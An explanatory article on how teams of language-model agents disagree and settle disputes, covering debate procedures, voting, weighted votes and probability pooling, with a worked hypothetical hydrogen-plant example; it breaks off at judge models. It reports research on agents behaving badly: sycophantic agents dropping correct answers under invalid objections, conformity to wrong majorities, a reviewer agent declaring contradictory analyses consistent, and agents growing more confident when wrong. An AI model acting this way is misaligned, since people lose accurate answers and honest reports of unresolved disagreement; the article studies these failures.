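# How Specialised AI Agents Debate and Resolve Conflicts in Science, Engineering and Economics

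## What does it mean for specialised AI agents to disagree?

A team of specialised AI agents is a group of programs, each built on a language model and responsible for its own field or concern, that work together on one problem. Researchers have built such teams for medical diagnosis, programming, computer security and other tasks. A phishing detector called PhishDebate, for example, has separate agents for a web page's code, its address, its content and the brand it claims to belong to. Agents in such a team often reach different conclusions, so its designers have to decide whether the agents should argue further, vote, accept a judge's ruling, run an experiment or ask a person. The right choice depends largely on what the agents disagree about and what counts as a resolution.

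*AI Agent Systems*, a survey by Xu (2026), describes an agent as a language model inside a loop. On each pass, the agent takes in an observation, retrieves relevant information from its memory and proposes an action, such as a search or a calculation. After a checking step validates the proposal, the agent carries it out and stores the result in memory for the next pass. The language model is called the agent's base model, and several agents can run on the same one.

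### Four ways to make a specialist

The easiest way to specialise an agent is to write a role into its instructions, such as one sentence telling it that it is a safety engineer who looks for overlooked failures. A designer can also give the agent data or tools that the others lack, such as a corrosion database or a process simulator. *Dynamic Knowledge Integration in Multi-Agent Systems for Content Inference* (2025) describes a team whose agents consulted different domain databases to infer a scientific paper's abstract from its title. The team beat single agents, and experts restricted to their own field's data gave more precise and consistent outputs. A deeper form of specialisation is further training on material from a field, which changes the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Finally, the agents can run on different base models.

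A role changes what an agent attends to more than what it knows. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies of multi-agent debate, in which agents answer, read one another's answers and revise. It distinguishes prompting, which brings out abilities a model already has without changing its parameters, from retrieval, which brings in knowledge from outside. A model in the role of a chemist has been trained on no more chemistry than the same model in the role of an economist. The role affects which part of the problem the model takes up first and what it tends to object to. This can help the model bring up relevant facts it would otherwise leave out, but two agents that differ only in their roles still have the same gaps in their knowledge.

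This argument rests mostly on how the technique works, and its experimental support is limited. Motger and colleagues cite one group who found that giving agents distinct personas may not make them reason differently, so the group gave them different reasoning strategies as well. Motger and colleagues also complain that researchers rarely vary the type of diversity on its own, so nobody can say with much confidence which type helps.

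Designers have still mostly relied on personas, the easy option. Of the 151 debate designs in the review, 53.6% gave the agents distinct personas, but only 27.8% mixed base models within a debate and only 6.0% let agents retrieve outside knowledge. Mixing models does make results harder to interpret, since a mixed team may score higher simply because one of its models is stronger. Xu recommends giving each role its own tools and having agents hand over explicit plans and records, so that evidence can settle disputes that would otherwise continue as free-form argument.

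### A hydrogen plant

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a company asks three agents, a chemist, an engineer and an economist, whether to build a plant that makes hydrogen by splitting water with electricity. The membrane that keeps the hydrogen and oxygen apart wears out and is expensive to replace. The chemist agent estimates that the membrane will last 80,000 hours of operation, while the engineer agent estimates 48,000.

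If both figures refer to the same membrane under the same conditions, the agents disagree about a fact, and at least one figure is wrong. Talking helps only if one agent has information that the other lacks. To get further, somebody has to test membranes or find maintenance records.

Now suppose that the chemist's figure comes from cells running at a steady load, and the engineer's from cells whose power rose and fell with the wind. Both can be right, and the disagreement is then about which pattern of use to model. On steady power the plant runs 8,000 hours a year and the membrane lasts ten years. On wind power the membrane lasts fewer operating hours, but the plant runs only 4,000 hours a year, so it lasts twelve years. Over a plant life of twenty years the company buys one replacement either way. But if an economist agent enters the more cautious figure of 48,000 hours in a spreadsheet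 built for steady running, it gets six years and three replacements, which neither colleague's evidence supports. Splitting the difference at 64,000 hours gives eight years and two replacements, which their evidence doesn't support either.

Suppose next that the agents have resolved all this and also agree that an extra set of gas sensors would cost €8 million and cut the yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000. The engineer agent recommends the sensors and the economist agent does not. This is a disagreement of value, about how to weigh cost against risk, so further measurement cannot settle it. The agents can still show what each position implies. Over twenty years the sensors would prevent 0.015 explosions on average, so buying them makes sense if preventing one explosion is worth more than about €530 million. The company, its regulator and the people who live nearby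 should decide whether it is worth that much.

Disagreements of wording are easier to resolve, once someone notices them. The economist agent may call the project viable, meaning that it will earn back its cost, while the engineer agent says it isn't, meaning that the design is not yet safe to run. They could argue for several rounds even though their beliefs don't conflict. Shared wording that hides a real disagreement is more dangerous. All three agents might endorse "viable with suitable safeguards", and leaving "suitable" undefined would obscure the dispute over the sensors.

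Real disputes mix these kinds, and there are other ways to sort them. Khalil, Abdel-Aziz and colleagues (2014), in *Intelligent Techniques for Resolving Conflicts of Knowledge in Multi-Agent Decision Support Systems*, repeat an older list that includes conflicts of belief, conflicts between different ways of representing knowledge, and struggles over who controls a resource or manages the shared knowledge. Their list puts fact and modelling together under belief, which seems a mistake because the two need such different treatment. But they also point out that conflicting expert judgements suggest someone has specified the system wrongly, perhaps in more than one place. In the membrane example, the gap between 80,000 and 48,000 hours was the clue that nobody had told the agents where the electricity would come from.

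The kind of disagreement should also affect how the agents talk. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) describes formal dialogue rules that specify which moves a participant may make and when the exchange ends. These rules differ depending on whether the participants are seeking information, deliberating or negotiating. A debate with a fixed number of rounds handles the disagreements about the membrane and the sensors in the same way.

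### What counts as a resolution

People use "resolution" for at least four outcomes. The first is agreement, where all three agents end up recommending the same thing. The second is a decision despite disagreement, where a vote or a judge picks an answer but the engineer agent keeps its position. Khalil and colleagues place arbitration here, because the parties must accept an arbitrator's ruling but can reject a mediator's proposal. The third is a verified answer, which comes from a test whose result does not depend on the agents' opinions, such as running the membrane until it fails. The fourth is a recorded dissent, where the team recommends building but includes the engineer agent's objection and the evidence that would remove it.

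Which of these to aim for depends on the dispute. The dispute over the membrane's life has a verifiable answer, but the one over the sensors does not, so a recorded dissent is probably the most useful thing the agents can give the people who must choose the sensors. Existing designs mostly produce agreement or a decision. Of the 151 designs in Motger and colleagues' review, 97 formally specify how to settle on an answer. Of those 97, 46.4% use a majority vote and 20.6% keep the agents talking until they are unanimous. Only 6.0% of all 151 designs include an agent whose job is to verify claims, and that role ranges from checking facts to running tests on code.

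Verification does not always end an argument either. *Risk Agoras* (2013), a proposal for formal argument about scientific claims, borrows the philosopher Pera's picture of science as a conversation among an investigator, nature and a sceptical community. In this picture, experimental results reach the investigator only through the community's interpretation. For example, if a laboratory runs the membrane hot to simulate ten years of wear in three months, someone has to judge whether the heat produces comparable wear. *Risk Agoras* therefore adopts the norms that anyone may contest a proposed explanation and that an explanation the community has accepted can still be overturned later. On that view, a dissent is worth keeping even after the test results come in.

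Agreement between agents is weaker evidence that they are right when they would probably have agreed even if they were wrong. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time, so a unanimous answer is correct in about 98% of cases. If they run on one base model and always make the same mistakes, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time, no more often than one agent alone. The unanimous report looks the same in both cases, so it is easy to trust too much. Real teams fall somewhere in between because their members' errors are correlated, meaning that they coincide more often than they would by chance. Discussion makes agreement even harder to interpret, because an agent that changes its answer after reading the others may have found a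 better reason or may just have gone along with them.

Agents sometimes appear to agree when they do not. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), a study of teams of medical agents, describes a case in which agents read the same sign in the skull as evidence of opposite rotations of the sphenoid, a bone at the skull's base. The agent that reviewed their work called the analyses consistent and carried the contradiction into the final answer. Unresolved conflicts of this sort affected 9.33% of the audited cases. In one system, MedAgents, the rate among audited steps was 4.7% at the first review and 76.4% in the second round of analysis. The second figure probably describes a small set of hard cases, since the overall rate is much lower, but it suggests that another round of discussion often fails to resolve a contradiction.

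### Before language models

Researchers were getting programs to negotiate more than forty years ago, at first over who should do which job. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a network in which a processor with a task announces it, other processors bid by describing what they can do, and the first processor awards the contract. Each side judges by its own criteria. In the paper's example, a sensor network that maps vehicle traffic, the processors handing out work look for sensors spread across the area, while each sensor looks for the nearest processor. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) presented the contract net as a framework for cooperation between loosely connected problem solvers. The contract net assigns tasks but does not check whether the winner's report is true.

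Kornfeld and Hewitt (1981), in *The Scientific Community Metaphor*, came closer to the problem of conflicting claims. They argued that science succeeds because many people work at once and it tolerates a plurality of views, and they developed a variant of a programming language, Ether, to imitate some of this. Hewitt's later account, *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009), describes such a system. Nobody can undo a publication, the system records where each piece of information came from, and publications may contradict one another, with no central arbiter of truth. Contradictions can stand for as long as it takes to sort them out, which suits a research community better than a company that must decide on its hydrogen plant by a deadline.

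*Response Generation in Collaborative Negotiation* (Chu-Carroll and Carberry, 1995) describes a detailed procedure for two parties who hold conflicting beliefs and need a joint plan. One party proposes a belief and the other evaluates it. If the second party does not accept the belief, it proposes a modification, which the first party evaluates in turn. Each proposal is a tree, with the main claim at the root and the supporting evidence below it, and evaluation starts from the lowest evidence and works upwards. Every belief has a strength (warranted, strong or weak), and a piece of evidence is only as strong as the belief it rests on or the link from that belief to the claim, whichever is weaker. When the evidence for and against a claim is too evenly balanced to decide, the parties share more information before either tries to persuade the other.

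In their example, a system and a user discuss a university timetable. The system believes that Dr Smith will teach the AI course next semester. The user replies that he will not, because he is going on sabbatical. The system accepts that a sabbatical would rule out teaching, but has a warranted belief that Smith has postponed it until 1997. The sabbatical is therefore the crux, the premise on which the disagreement depends, and the procedure gives priority to arguing about it before the course.

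In this model, Chu-Carroll and Carberry assume that the parties are honest and will give way to convincing evidence, unlike in an argument that each side is trying to win. The parties also ignore a conflict over evidence if they already agree on the main claim. This rule saves time in planning a timetable, but it looks riskier for the hydrogen plant, because the chemist and economist agents could both recommend building for reasons that contradict each other, and no one would find out.

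Language models removed the need to write out beliefs and strengths by hand. In the debates that began in 2023, the agents exchange text, as they do in 99.3% of the designs that Motger and colleagues reviewed. The early papers differed on what a debate was for. Du and colleagues had several copies of a model work towards a common final answer, Chan and colleagues did not require consensus, and Liang and colleagues had the agents argue tit for tat before a judge. Oversight debate is a separate idea, in which two AIs argue opposite sides so that a weaker judge can tell which is right. Some researchers have since brought back formal rules, using a language model to extract the arguments from text and a formal system to work out which ones survive. Any guarantee from the formal system then holds only if the model extracted the arguments accurately and completely, as *Open Challenges and Opportunities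 in Human-Agent Systems* warns.

In January 2026, Xu still listed resolving disagreements reliably among the field's open problems. Agents with the same blind spots can amplify an error by debating it, and the mechanism that combines their answers may be poorly calibrated. Xu suggests requiring agents to cite their tools' outputs and tie their criticisms to the record of what another agent did, and using structured votes or verification. Xu says only that these measures "may" reduce the errors that agents make together.

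## How do agents debate, and does debate improve their answers?

Most debates between agents follow the procedure that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, which has five steps.

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. A program copies each agent's answer and reasoning into the instructions of the others.
3. Each agent writes a new answer, which may repeat its old one.
4. The program repeats the exchange until a stopping rule applies, such as a fixed number of rounds or unanimity.
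5. A majority vote, a judge or some other rule turns the last answers into one.

Suppose three agents have to work out how many times the hydrogen company will replace a membrane in twenty years. They are told that the membrane lasts 48,000 hours and that the plant runs on wind power for 4,000 hours a year. One agent correctly answers "once". The other two assume 8,000 hours a year, as if the plant had steady power, and answer "three times". In the next round, the first agent could point to the 4,000 hours in the question, and the others could check it and correct themselves. Or the first agent could switch to "three times" because it is outnumbered. Whether debate helps depends on which of these happens more often.

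### Who reads whom, and in what role

In 72.2% of the designs that Motger and colleagues reviewed, every agent reads what every other agent writes. The alternatives include chains, rings and sparse networks in which each agent reads only a few neighbours, which takes less computation and sometimes works as well. Agents all write at once in 47.0% of the designs and take turns in 42.4%. When agents take turns, the first speaker can influence everyone who follows, but researchers rarely control for speaking order.

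Some agents have a job other than answering. A summariser, which 21.9% of the designs include, condenses the discussion, and a moderator (17.2%) decides who speaks. A sceptic or devil's advocate is told to look for faults. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines an adversarial debate in which one agent proposes a solution, a second proposes a counter-solution, the two rebut each other for several rounds, and a judge reads the whole transcript before deciding. The second agent has to oppose the first even when the first is right, so every solution is challenged, but the judge has to recognise when an objection is wrong.

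Agents can also state how confident they are. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues that compared a plain vote with votes weighted by either the agents' stated confidence or their calibrated confidence, which is adjusted to better match how often they are right. Weighting by calibrated confidence did slightly better than the other two methods.

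### Voting accounts for most of the gain

Early papers often compared a debating team with a single agent. This comparison mixes two effects, because the team makes several attempts at the question and also discusses it. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effects by taking a majority vote on the agents' first answers, before any agent had read the others' answers. They used teams of five identical agents on seven sets of questions, ranging from arithmetic to medicine and common sense.

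| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote alone did better than the debate and used less computation. Longer debates did worse, with the averages falling to 70.5% and 67.6% after five rounds. With both models, a centralised version in which one agent combined the others' answers each round scored below a single agent.

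The averages somewhat overstate voting's advantage over debate. Nearly all of its lead with Qwen comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six sets, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, voting keeps a lead of about two and a half points even without arithmetic. These are small models by today's standards, but Choi and colleagues also found that voting and debate scored roughly the same when three GPT-4 agents answered four sets of questions. Giving the agents different personas also made little difference. On medical questions, a debate between personas such as a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for the vote, a difference of five questions out of 272.

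Faulty marking may partly explain why earlier papers reported that debate beat voting. On a set of school mathematics problems, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% when marked with the software from Du and colleagues' paper, which picks the final answer out of an agent's text. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to write their final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. The old software had apparently marked many correct answers wrong, more often for voting than for debate.

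### Why discussion may leave beliefs unchanged

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical model of this result. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer, representing how strongly it favours that answer. Its chance of giving an answer is that answer's weight divided by the sum of its weights. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, itself included. If an agent's weight for the right answer is *a*, its weights sum to *A*, and *c* of the *n* agents answer correctly, its chance of giving the right answer moves from *a*/*A* to (*a* + *c*)/(*A* + *n*).

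Take three identical agents that start with 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so that each has a 60% chance of being right. One round of debate can go four ways:

| Agents that answered correctly | Chance of this | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 60%, the same as the starting belief. The average matches the starting belief for any starting numbers, because *c* is on average *n* times *a*/*A*, and substituting that into the formula gives *a*/*A*. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. It can move up or down, but its expected next value always equals its present value.

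Voting does improve accuracy. If the three agents vote before debating, the majority is right 64.8% of the time, and with 25 such agents it would be right about 85% of the time. If the three vote after one round of debate, the majority is right only 64.2% of the time, because they have all taken the same first-round answers into account. If those answers happened to be mostly wrong, all three agents are more likely to be wrong in the next round.

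The proof covers identical agents that all read one another. When the agents differ, an individual's belief can drift, but Choi and colleagues show that the team's pooled belief still stays the same on average if all the agents read one another and hold their beliefs equally firmly. Making the agents different is therefore not enough to make debate useful.

In the model, agents count answers and ignore the reasons given for them, so a wrong answer influences them as much as a right one. Debate has to break this assumption to be useful. If right answers come with better arguments and each counts double, the expected belief in the right answer in the example above rises from 60% to 66% in one round. If wrong answers are more persuasive and count double instead, it falls to 53%.

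To estimate how much debate could improve accuracy, Choi and colleagues ran debates in which any agent that reached the right answer kept it. With Qwen, average accuracy rose to 82.9% after five rounds, compared with 76.9% for voting. This method can't be used in practice because it requires an answer key. They also tried a version without one, in which agents keep an answer that matches the previous round's majority. It scored 76.3% after two rounds, which was better than ordinary debate but worse than voting.

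Real debates fit the model only roughly. The agents' average accuracy stayed fairly level across rounds on most question sets, but with Qwen on formal logic it fell from 49% in the first round to 40% in the fifth. On arithmetic, the debating Qwen agents averaged 54% in the first recorded round, compared with 81% for one agent working alone. If that round came after the first exchange, as it probably did, reading one another's answers made the agents much less accurate, which the model does not predict.

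### One agent with the same budget

Five agents that vote still use about five times the computation of one agent, which may be the only reason they do better. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, the units of text that a model produces while reasoning before it answers. They tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two sets of questions that required connecting several facts. In the debate condition, two agents split the token limit between them, answered separately and criticised each other, and a further call to the model combined the results.

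With a limit of 1,000 tokens, single agents averaged 41.8% and debates 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the averages were nearly equal, at 42.6% for single agents and 42.0% for debates. Debate led by 37.0% to 29.0% at 100 tokens, but a limit that low leaves hardly any room for reasoning. It also led with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set, scoring 47.0% against 41.9% with 5,000 tokens. Some of that advantage came from the single agent stopping early. When Tran and Kiela told it to consider the question's ambiguities and possible readings first, it reached 45.5%.

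If anything, the comparison gave the teams an advantage, because they had the same token limit as the single agent but used more of it. With the 1,000-token limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone used an average of 217 to 286 thinking tokens, depending on which system got the question right, while a team whose agents worked in sequence used 483 to 565.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that a message based only on a text can't contain more information about the answer than the text itself. So an agent that reads everything and uses it perfectly will do at least as well as a team whose members pass one another summaries. Real models don't use what they read perfectly, however. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the text given to the agents with random words or word fragments, the team working in sequence did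 better than the single agent. The theorem also doesn't account for the effort of reasoning, so it doesn't rule out that criticism could help a model notice something it had overlooked.

### How an agent drops a right answer

Conformity means adopting an answer because others hold it. It can make an agent abandon a right answer without seeing any good argument against it. Suppose the agent from the example above, with 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, is in a team of five where the other four have answered wrongly. After one round, its belief in the right answer falls from 3/5 (60%) to 4/10 (40%), so it will now probably give the wrong answer. If it does, a debate that stops when all the agents agree will end on that wrong answer. If the debate continues, the others will read five wrong answers in the next round instead of four.

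Deferring to the other four agents would be reasonable if they had worked independently, but not if they share a base model and its mistakes. Agents may also defer because of their instructions. Choi and colleagues told each agent to treat the other agents' opinions "as additional advice" for revising its own.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to, whether or not they are right. It makes conformity worse because an agent may give in to a single confident objection. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models gave up correct answers when a partner raised invalid objections, and in which weaker models yielded to more assertive ones.

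Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied how often communication failures happen. They ran 7,300 tasks in fields such as medicine, finance and coding, and collected 3,211 debates of more than one round that ended in a wrong answer. A language model labelled what went wrong in each, and its labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 200. For comparison, the team labelled 500 debates that ended correctly.

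Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35%. Afterwards, however, the agents settled on an answer too early in 71% of the failed debates but only 20% of the successful ones, and they stuck with a wrong understanding of the question in 60% against 8%. Problems with consensus became more common in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers. Stated confidence was little help in spotting these problems, because agents grew more confident even when they were wrong.

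An agent that started with the right answer but was in the minority failed to change the outcome in 13.5% of debates and succeeded in 5.8%. The gap was widest on ethics questions, where such agents failed in 28.8% of debates and succeeded in 1.9%.

In the same data, however, the final answers were on balance better than the initial majority's, a result that Pitre and colleagues do not emphasise and that Choi and colleagues' model would not predict. The initial majority was wrong in 61% of debates, and the team corrected it in a third of these. It was right in the other 39%, and the team abandoned it in only about a tenth of those. One likely reason for the improvement is that some teams could look things up while they debated. Medical questions, where the discussions relied more on evidence, supplied a large share of the corrections, but on ethics, teams abandoned a right majority almost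 four times as often as they corrected a wrong one.

### Disagreement that changes no one's position

If agents give in too easily, a designer might tell them to be more critical. Qian tested such instructions on 50 survey questions that have no correct answer, all about social and political issues. Two or three agents, running on recent models such as GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8, first chose an option and then replied to one another. In each turn, an agent was told to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

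The instructions strongly affected what the agents wrote. They reported strong agreement with the previous message in 71–96% of friendly turns, depending on the team, and in 10–19% of hostile ones. But they switched options in only about 5% of turns, and 92–97% of the time they ended a debate with the option they started with. Qian also secretly told one agent to oppose the other's main conclusion. The other agent then changed its option 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% in ordinary debates.

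These agents seem more inclined to keep their own answers than to adopt those of others. This is partly because they often had little to disagree about, since they strongly agreed with most of what they read when given no instruction on tone. Stating an answer also seems to commit a model to it. Before the debate, Qwen3.8 assigned an average probability of 46% to the option it would later choose. This rose to 93% once the text it was reading included its own answer. Opposition made Qwen3.8 less willing to endorse the exact wording of its earlier reasons, though it kept its conclusion.

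Qian did not measure whether debate improved the answers, and on questions like these, keeping an answer is no more correct than changing it. The experiment shows, however, that a transcript full of objections is poor evidence that any agent reconsidered its answer. To know whether one did, a designer has to record each agent's answer before and after every turn.

### Different evidence and checkable errors

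Defenders of debate can reply that these experiments mostly gave every agent the same question and the same information, so the agents had little to teach one another. In one of Qian's debates, an agent did change its option because the other pointed out the ordinary reading of the survey question, which it had not considered. Qian suspects such gaps are more common between agents with different information or tools and recommends building teams from such agents, but leaves testing this to others.

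The chemist and engineer agents in the hydrogen example are in this position. One knows how well membranes last under steady power and the other how well they last under wind power, so each can tell the other something it couldn't have worked out alone. Tran and Kiela's theorem compares a team with a single agent that already has all the information, so it doesn't count against this exchange. It does suggest that a single agent may be the better design if it can read both sets of data. The case for debate is stronger when the data are confidential, too long for one agent to use well, or available only through separate tools.

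Pitre and colleagues found some evidence that access to information matters more than the number of agents. On two sets of questions that require combining facts, letting teams retrieve documents cut their failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Going from three agents to seven made no significant difference, and neither did giving the agents explicit roles. However, teams that had agreed too early were 2.8 times as likely as other teams at the same stage to later ignore a tool's result. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to have agents check their evidence before they seek agreement.

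Debate has another advantage over voting when any agent can check an error. In the membrane question, a vote on the first answers would have returned "three times" by two to one. In a debate, the agent in the minority could win only by pointing to the line that gives the figure of 4,000 hours, which the others can confirm much more easily than they could redo the whole problem. A false objection would fail the same check. Right answers can therefore come to count for more than wrong ones, as Choi and colleagues' model requires. This works less well for a claim like "this membrane will degrade faster than the chemist expects", which the agents cannot check by rereading the question.

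A designer who is unsure which case applies can find out with little extra work. The debate already begins with independent answers, so saving them and taking a vote shows what the team would have answered without debating. The debate is worthwhile only if it beats both that vote and a single agent with the same budget on a set of questions with known answers.

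## By what rules can a disagreement be settled?

If agents still disagree when the debate ends, the team needs a rule for turning several answers into one. Motger and colleagues found that 52.3% of the designs they reviewed let the agents decide collectively, usually by vote, while 39.1% let a single judge decide. Another 4.0% try for a collective answer first and use a judge only if that fails. In Pitre and colleagues' version of this approach, one model checked whether all the answers meant the same thing, ignoring differences in spelling or abbreviation. If they didn't, a moderator chose the most likely answer from all the rounds.

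The rules differ in how much a designer must know about the agents beforehand. A majority vote requires no such knowledge, while a weighted vote requires an estimate of how often each agent is right. A judge must be able to recognise a good argument, and a learned combiner needs many questions with known answers to train on.

### Majority vote

The usual argument for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it as the first and simplest of a group of results about group size and accuracy. The theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and that each voter picks the right one with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% if *p* is above one half, but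 falls if *p* is below one half.

A majority of three is right when all three agents are right or exactly two are, which has probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). For agents that are right 80% of the time, this is 89.6%. With five such agents it rises to 94.2%, and with eleven to 98.8%. If three agents are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time.

These gains depend on the agents making independent errors. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that if every pair of models has equally correlated errors, the team's error rate cannot fall below a certain level, however many models are added. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, also see a tension between independence and competence. For instance, giving every agent the same reliable handbook makes each one more accurate but also makes them share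 the handbook's mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that larger groups tend to be more reliable, but that huge groups appear infallible only because of unjustified assumptions.

The theorem also assumes that one answer is objectively correct, so it doesn't apply to a vote on whether the hydrogen company should buy the gas sensors.

Many questions have more than two possible answers. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that voting on these questions converges on the right answer if agents give it more often than any other, even if they give it less than half the time. If they give some wrong answer more often, extra votes make that wrong answer more likely to win. If an agent gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, then by the paper's formula, a vote over 1,000 independent attempts picks the right answer for fewer than one such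 question in 1,000.

Voting can also record more than each agent's favourite answer. Kaesberg's *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2024) describes three voting methods that Yang and colleagues tried with language models. In approval voting, an agent may vote for any number of answers. In ranked voting, it ranks the answers, and in cumulative voting, it divides a fixed number of points among them. The models voted inconsistently and were sensitive to the order of the options. In Kaesberg's own experiments with the Llama 3 family, requiring consensus worked better on knowledge questions, while voting and judges worked better on logic questions.

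### Weighting the votes

Condorcet's theorem treats all voters as equally good, which specialists are not. Suppose the hydrogen team has to answer a yes-or-no question about membranes. The chemist agent is right 90% of the time on such questions and the engineer and economist agents 60% each, with independent errors. The majority can be right in three ways:

- All three agents are right (32.4%).
- The chemist and exactly one colleague are right (43.2%).
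- Both colleagues are right and the chemist is wrong (3.6%).

The majority is therefore right 79.2% of the time, compared with 90% for the chemist alone. The colleagues correct the chemist in 3.6% of cases but overrule a right answer in 14.4%.

A weighted vote can fix this. The best weight for an agent that is right with probability *p* is its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which comes to about 2.20 for the chemist and 0.41 for each colleague. The two colleagues have a combined weight of only 0.81, so the chemist always outvotes them.

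The rule uses logarithms because independent evidence multiplies odds, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying. The odds that the chemist is right are 9 to 1, and for each colleague they are 1.5 to 1. If the chemist says yes and both colleagues say no, the odds in favour of yes are 9/(1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, assuming that yes and no were equally likely beforehand. The chance that the chemist is right therefore falls from 90% to 80%. If all three agree, it rises to 95%. The colleagues' votes never change the answer, but they help the company decide how much to rely on it.

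More accurate colleagues would also change the answer. If the two colleagues were each right 80% of the time, each would have a weight of 1.39, enough to outvote the chemist together, and the team would be right 92.8% of the time. They can outvote the chemist only if each is right more than 75% of the time, because at 75% their combined weight equals the chemist's.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that no rule using the same information can beat these weights if the agents' errors are independent. When the agents are equally accurate, the weights are equal and the best rule is an ordinary majority vote. If a question has *K* options and wrong answers are spread evenly over the incorrect ones, the weight becomes ln((*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)). With four options the chemist still outweighs two colleagues who agree, by 3.30 to 3.01. With six options the colleagues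 win, by 4.03 to 3.81, because two agents that choose wrong answers at random are less likely to choose the same one when there are more options.

### Why the weights are hard to obtain

Measuring an agent's accuracy requires a set of similar questions with known answers, and a team that advises on a new plant usually has few of these. An agent that gets 45 out of 50 test questions right could plausibly have a true accuracy of about 82% to 98%, so its weight could be anything from 1.5 to 3.9.

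Accuracy also varies from question to question. An agent that averages 90% may be right 99% of the time about familiar membranes and 60% of the time about new materials. Its proper weight would be 4.60 on the familiar ones and 0.41 on the new ones, so a fixed weight of 2.20 is wrong for both.

An agent's stated confidence is a poor substitute for its measured accuracy. If an agent that is right 60% of the time reports 95% confidence, its weight becomes 2.94 and it outvotes a chemist agent that reports its confidence honestly. Stated confidence can still help to rank one model's answers. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) took 16 answers per question from a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, and weighted them by its stated confidence. The weighted vote beat a plain majority vote on eight classification tasks, and scores from 0 to 10 worked better than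 three verbal levels. The paper does not treat this as evidence of calibration. A model can be more confident when it is right and still be far too confident overall. Comparing stated confidence between different models is even riskier.

Ai and colleagues tried to estimate accuracy without an answer key, from how often the agents agree. If errors are independent, an agent that often agrees with the others is probably accurate. They tested four models, including GPT-4o, on three sets of questions:

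| Average accuracy | Majority vote | Estimated weights | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences between two answers | 72.21% | 73.66% | 73.14% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 89.32% | 90.37% | 91.02% |
| Who will drop out of a maternal health programme | 85.24% | 85.78% | 85.32% |

The weighted vote beat the majority vote every time, but by at most a point and a half. The gain was small partly because the models were about equally good, and partly because all four gave the same answer to roughly half to two-thirds of the questions, where no weighting could change the result. The method has a weakness in teams that share a base model, since agents that make the same mistakes agree often and look accurate. It still beat majority voting when Ai and colleagues combined eight models, some from the same families.

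### Averaging probabilities

Agents can also report probabilities. *Linear pooling* averages them, weighted if one agent deserves more influence. *Logarithmic pooling* averages the log-odds and converts the result back into a probability. In both cases the weights add up to one.

The choice between linear and logarithmic pooling matters most when the agents' estimates are far apart. Suppose the engineer agent puts the chance that a new seal fails in its first year at 10%, and the chemist agent puts it at 0.1%. With equal weights, linear pooling gives about 5% and logarithmic pooling about 1%. If the chemist agent had said 0%, logarithmic pooling would have given 0%, even if the engineer agent's estimate had been much higher than 10%. Linear pooling would still have given 5% with the engineer agent at 10%, which makes it safer when only one agent may have noticed a danger.

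Logarithmic pooling handles new evidence better than linear pooling. Suppose a test result multiplies each agent's estimate of the odds of failure by ten. Logarithmic pooling gives the same result whether the agents update before or after they pool. With linear pooling, the pooled probability of failure is 27% if they update first and 35% if they pool first.

Neither method adds up separate evidence. If two agents start from even odds, run independent tests and each arrive at 80%, the combined odds should be 16 to 1, or 94%, but both kinds of average give 80%. Averaging makes sense when agents have read the same evidence differently, while agents with different evidence should add their log-odds. Most teams' evidence partly overlaps, and a designer has to judge by how much. Averaging also can't resolve a disagreement about what to model, as the meaningless 64,000-hour compromise on the membrane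 showed.

### Judges and lead agents

A judge model doesn't need estimates of the agents' accuracy, and it can choose one agent's answer over all the others if that agent's argument is better. But several irrelevant features of an answer can affect its choice.

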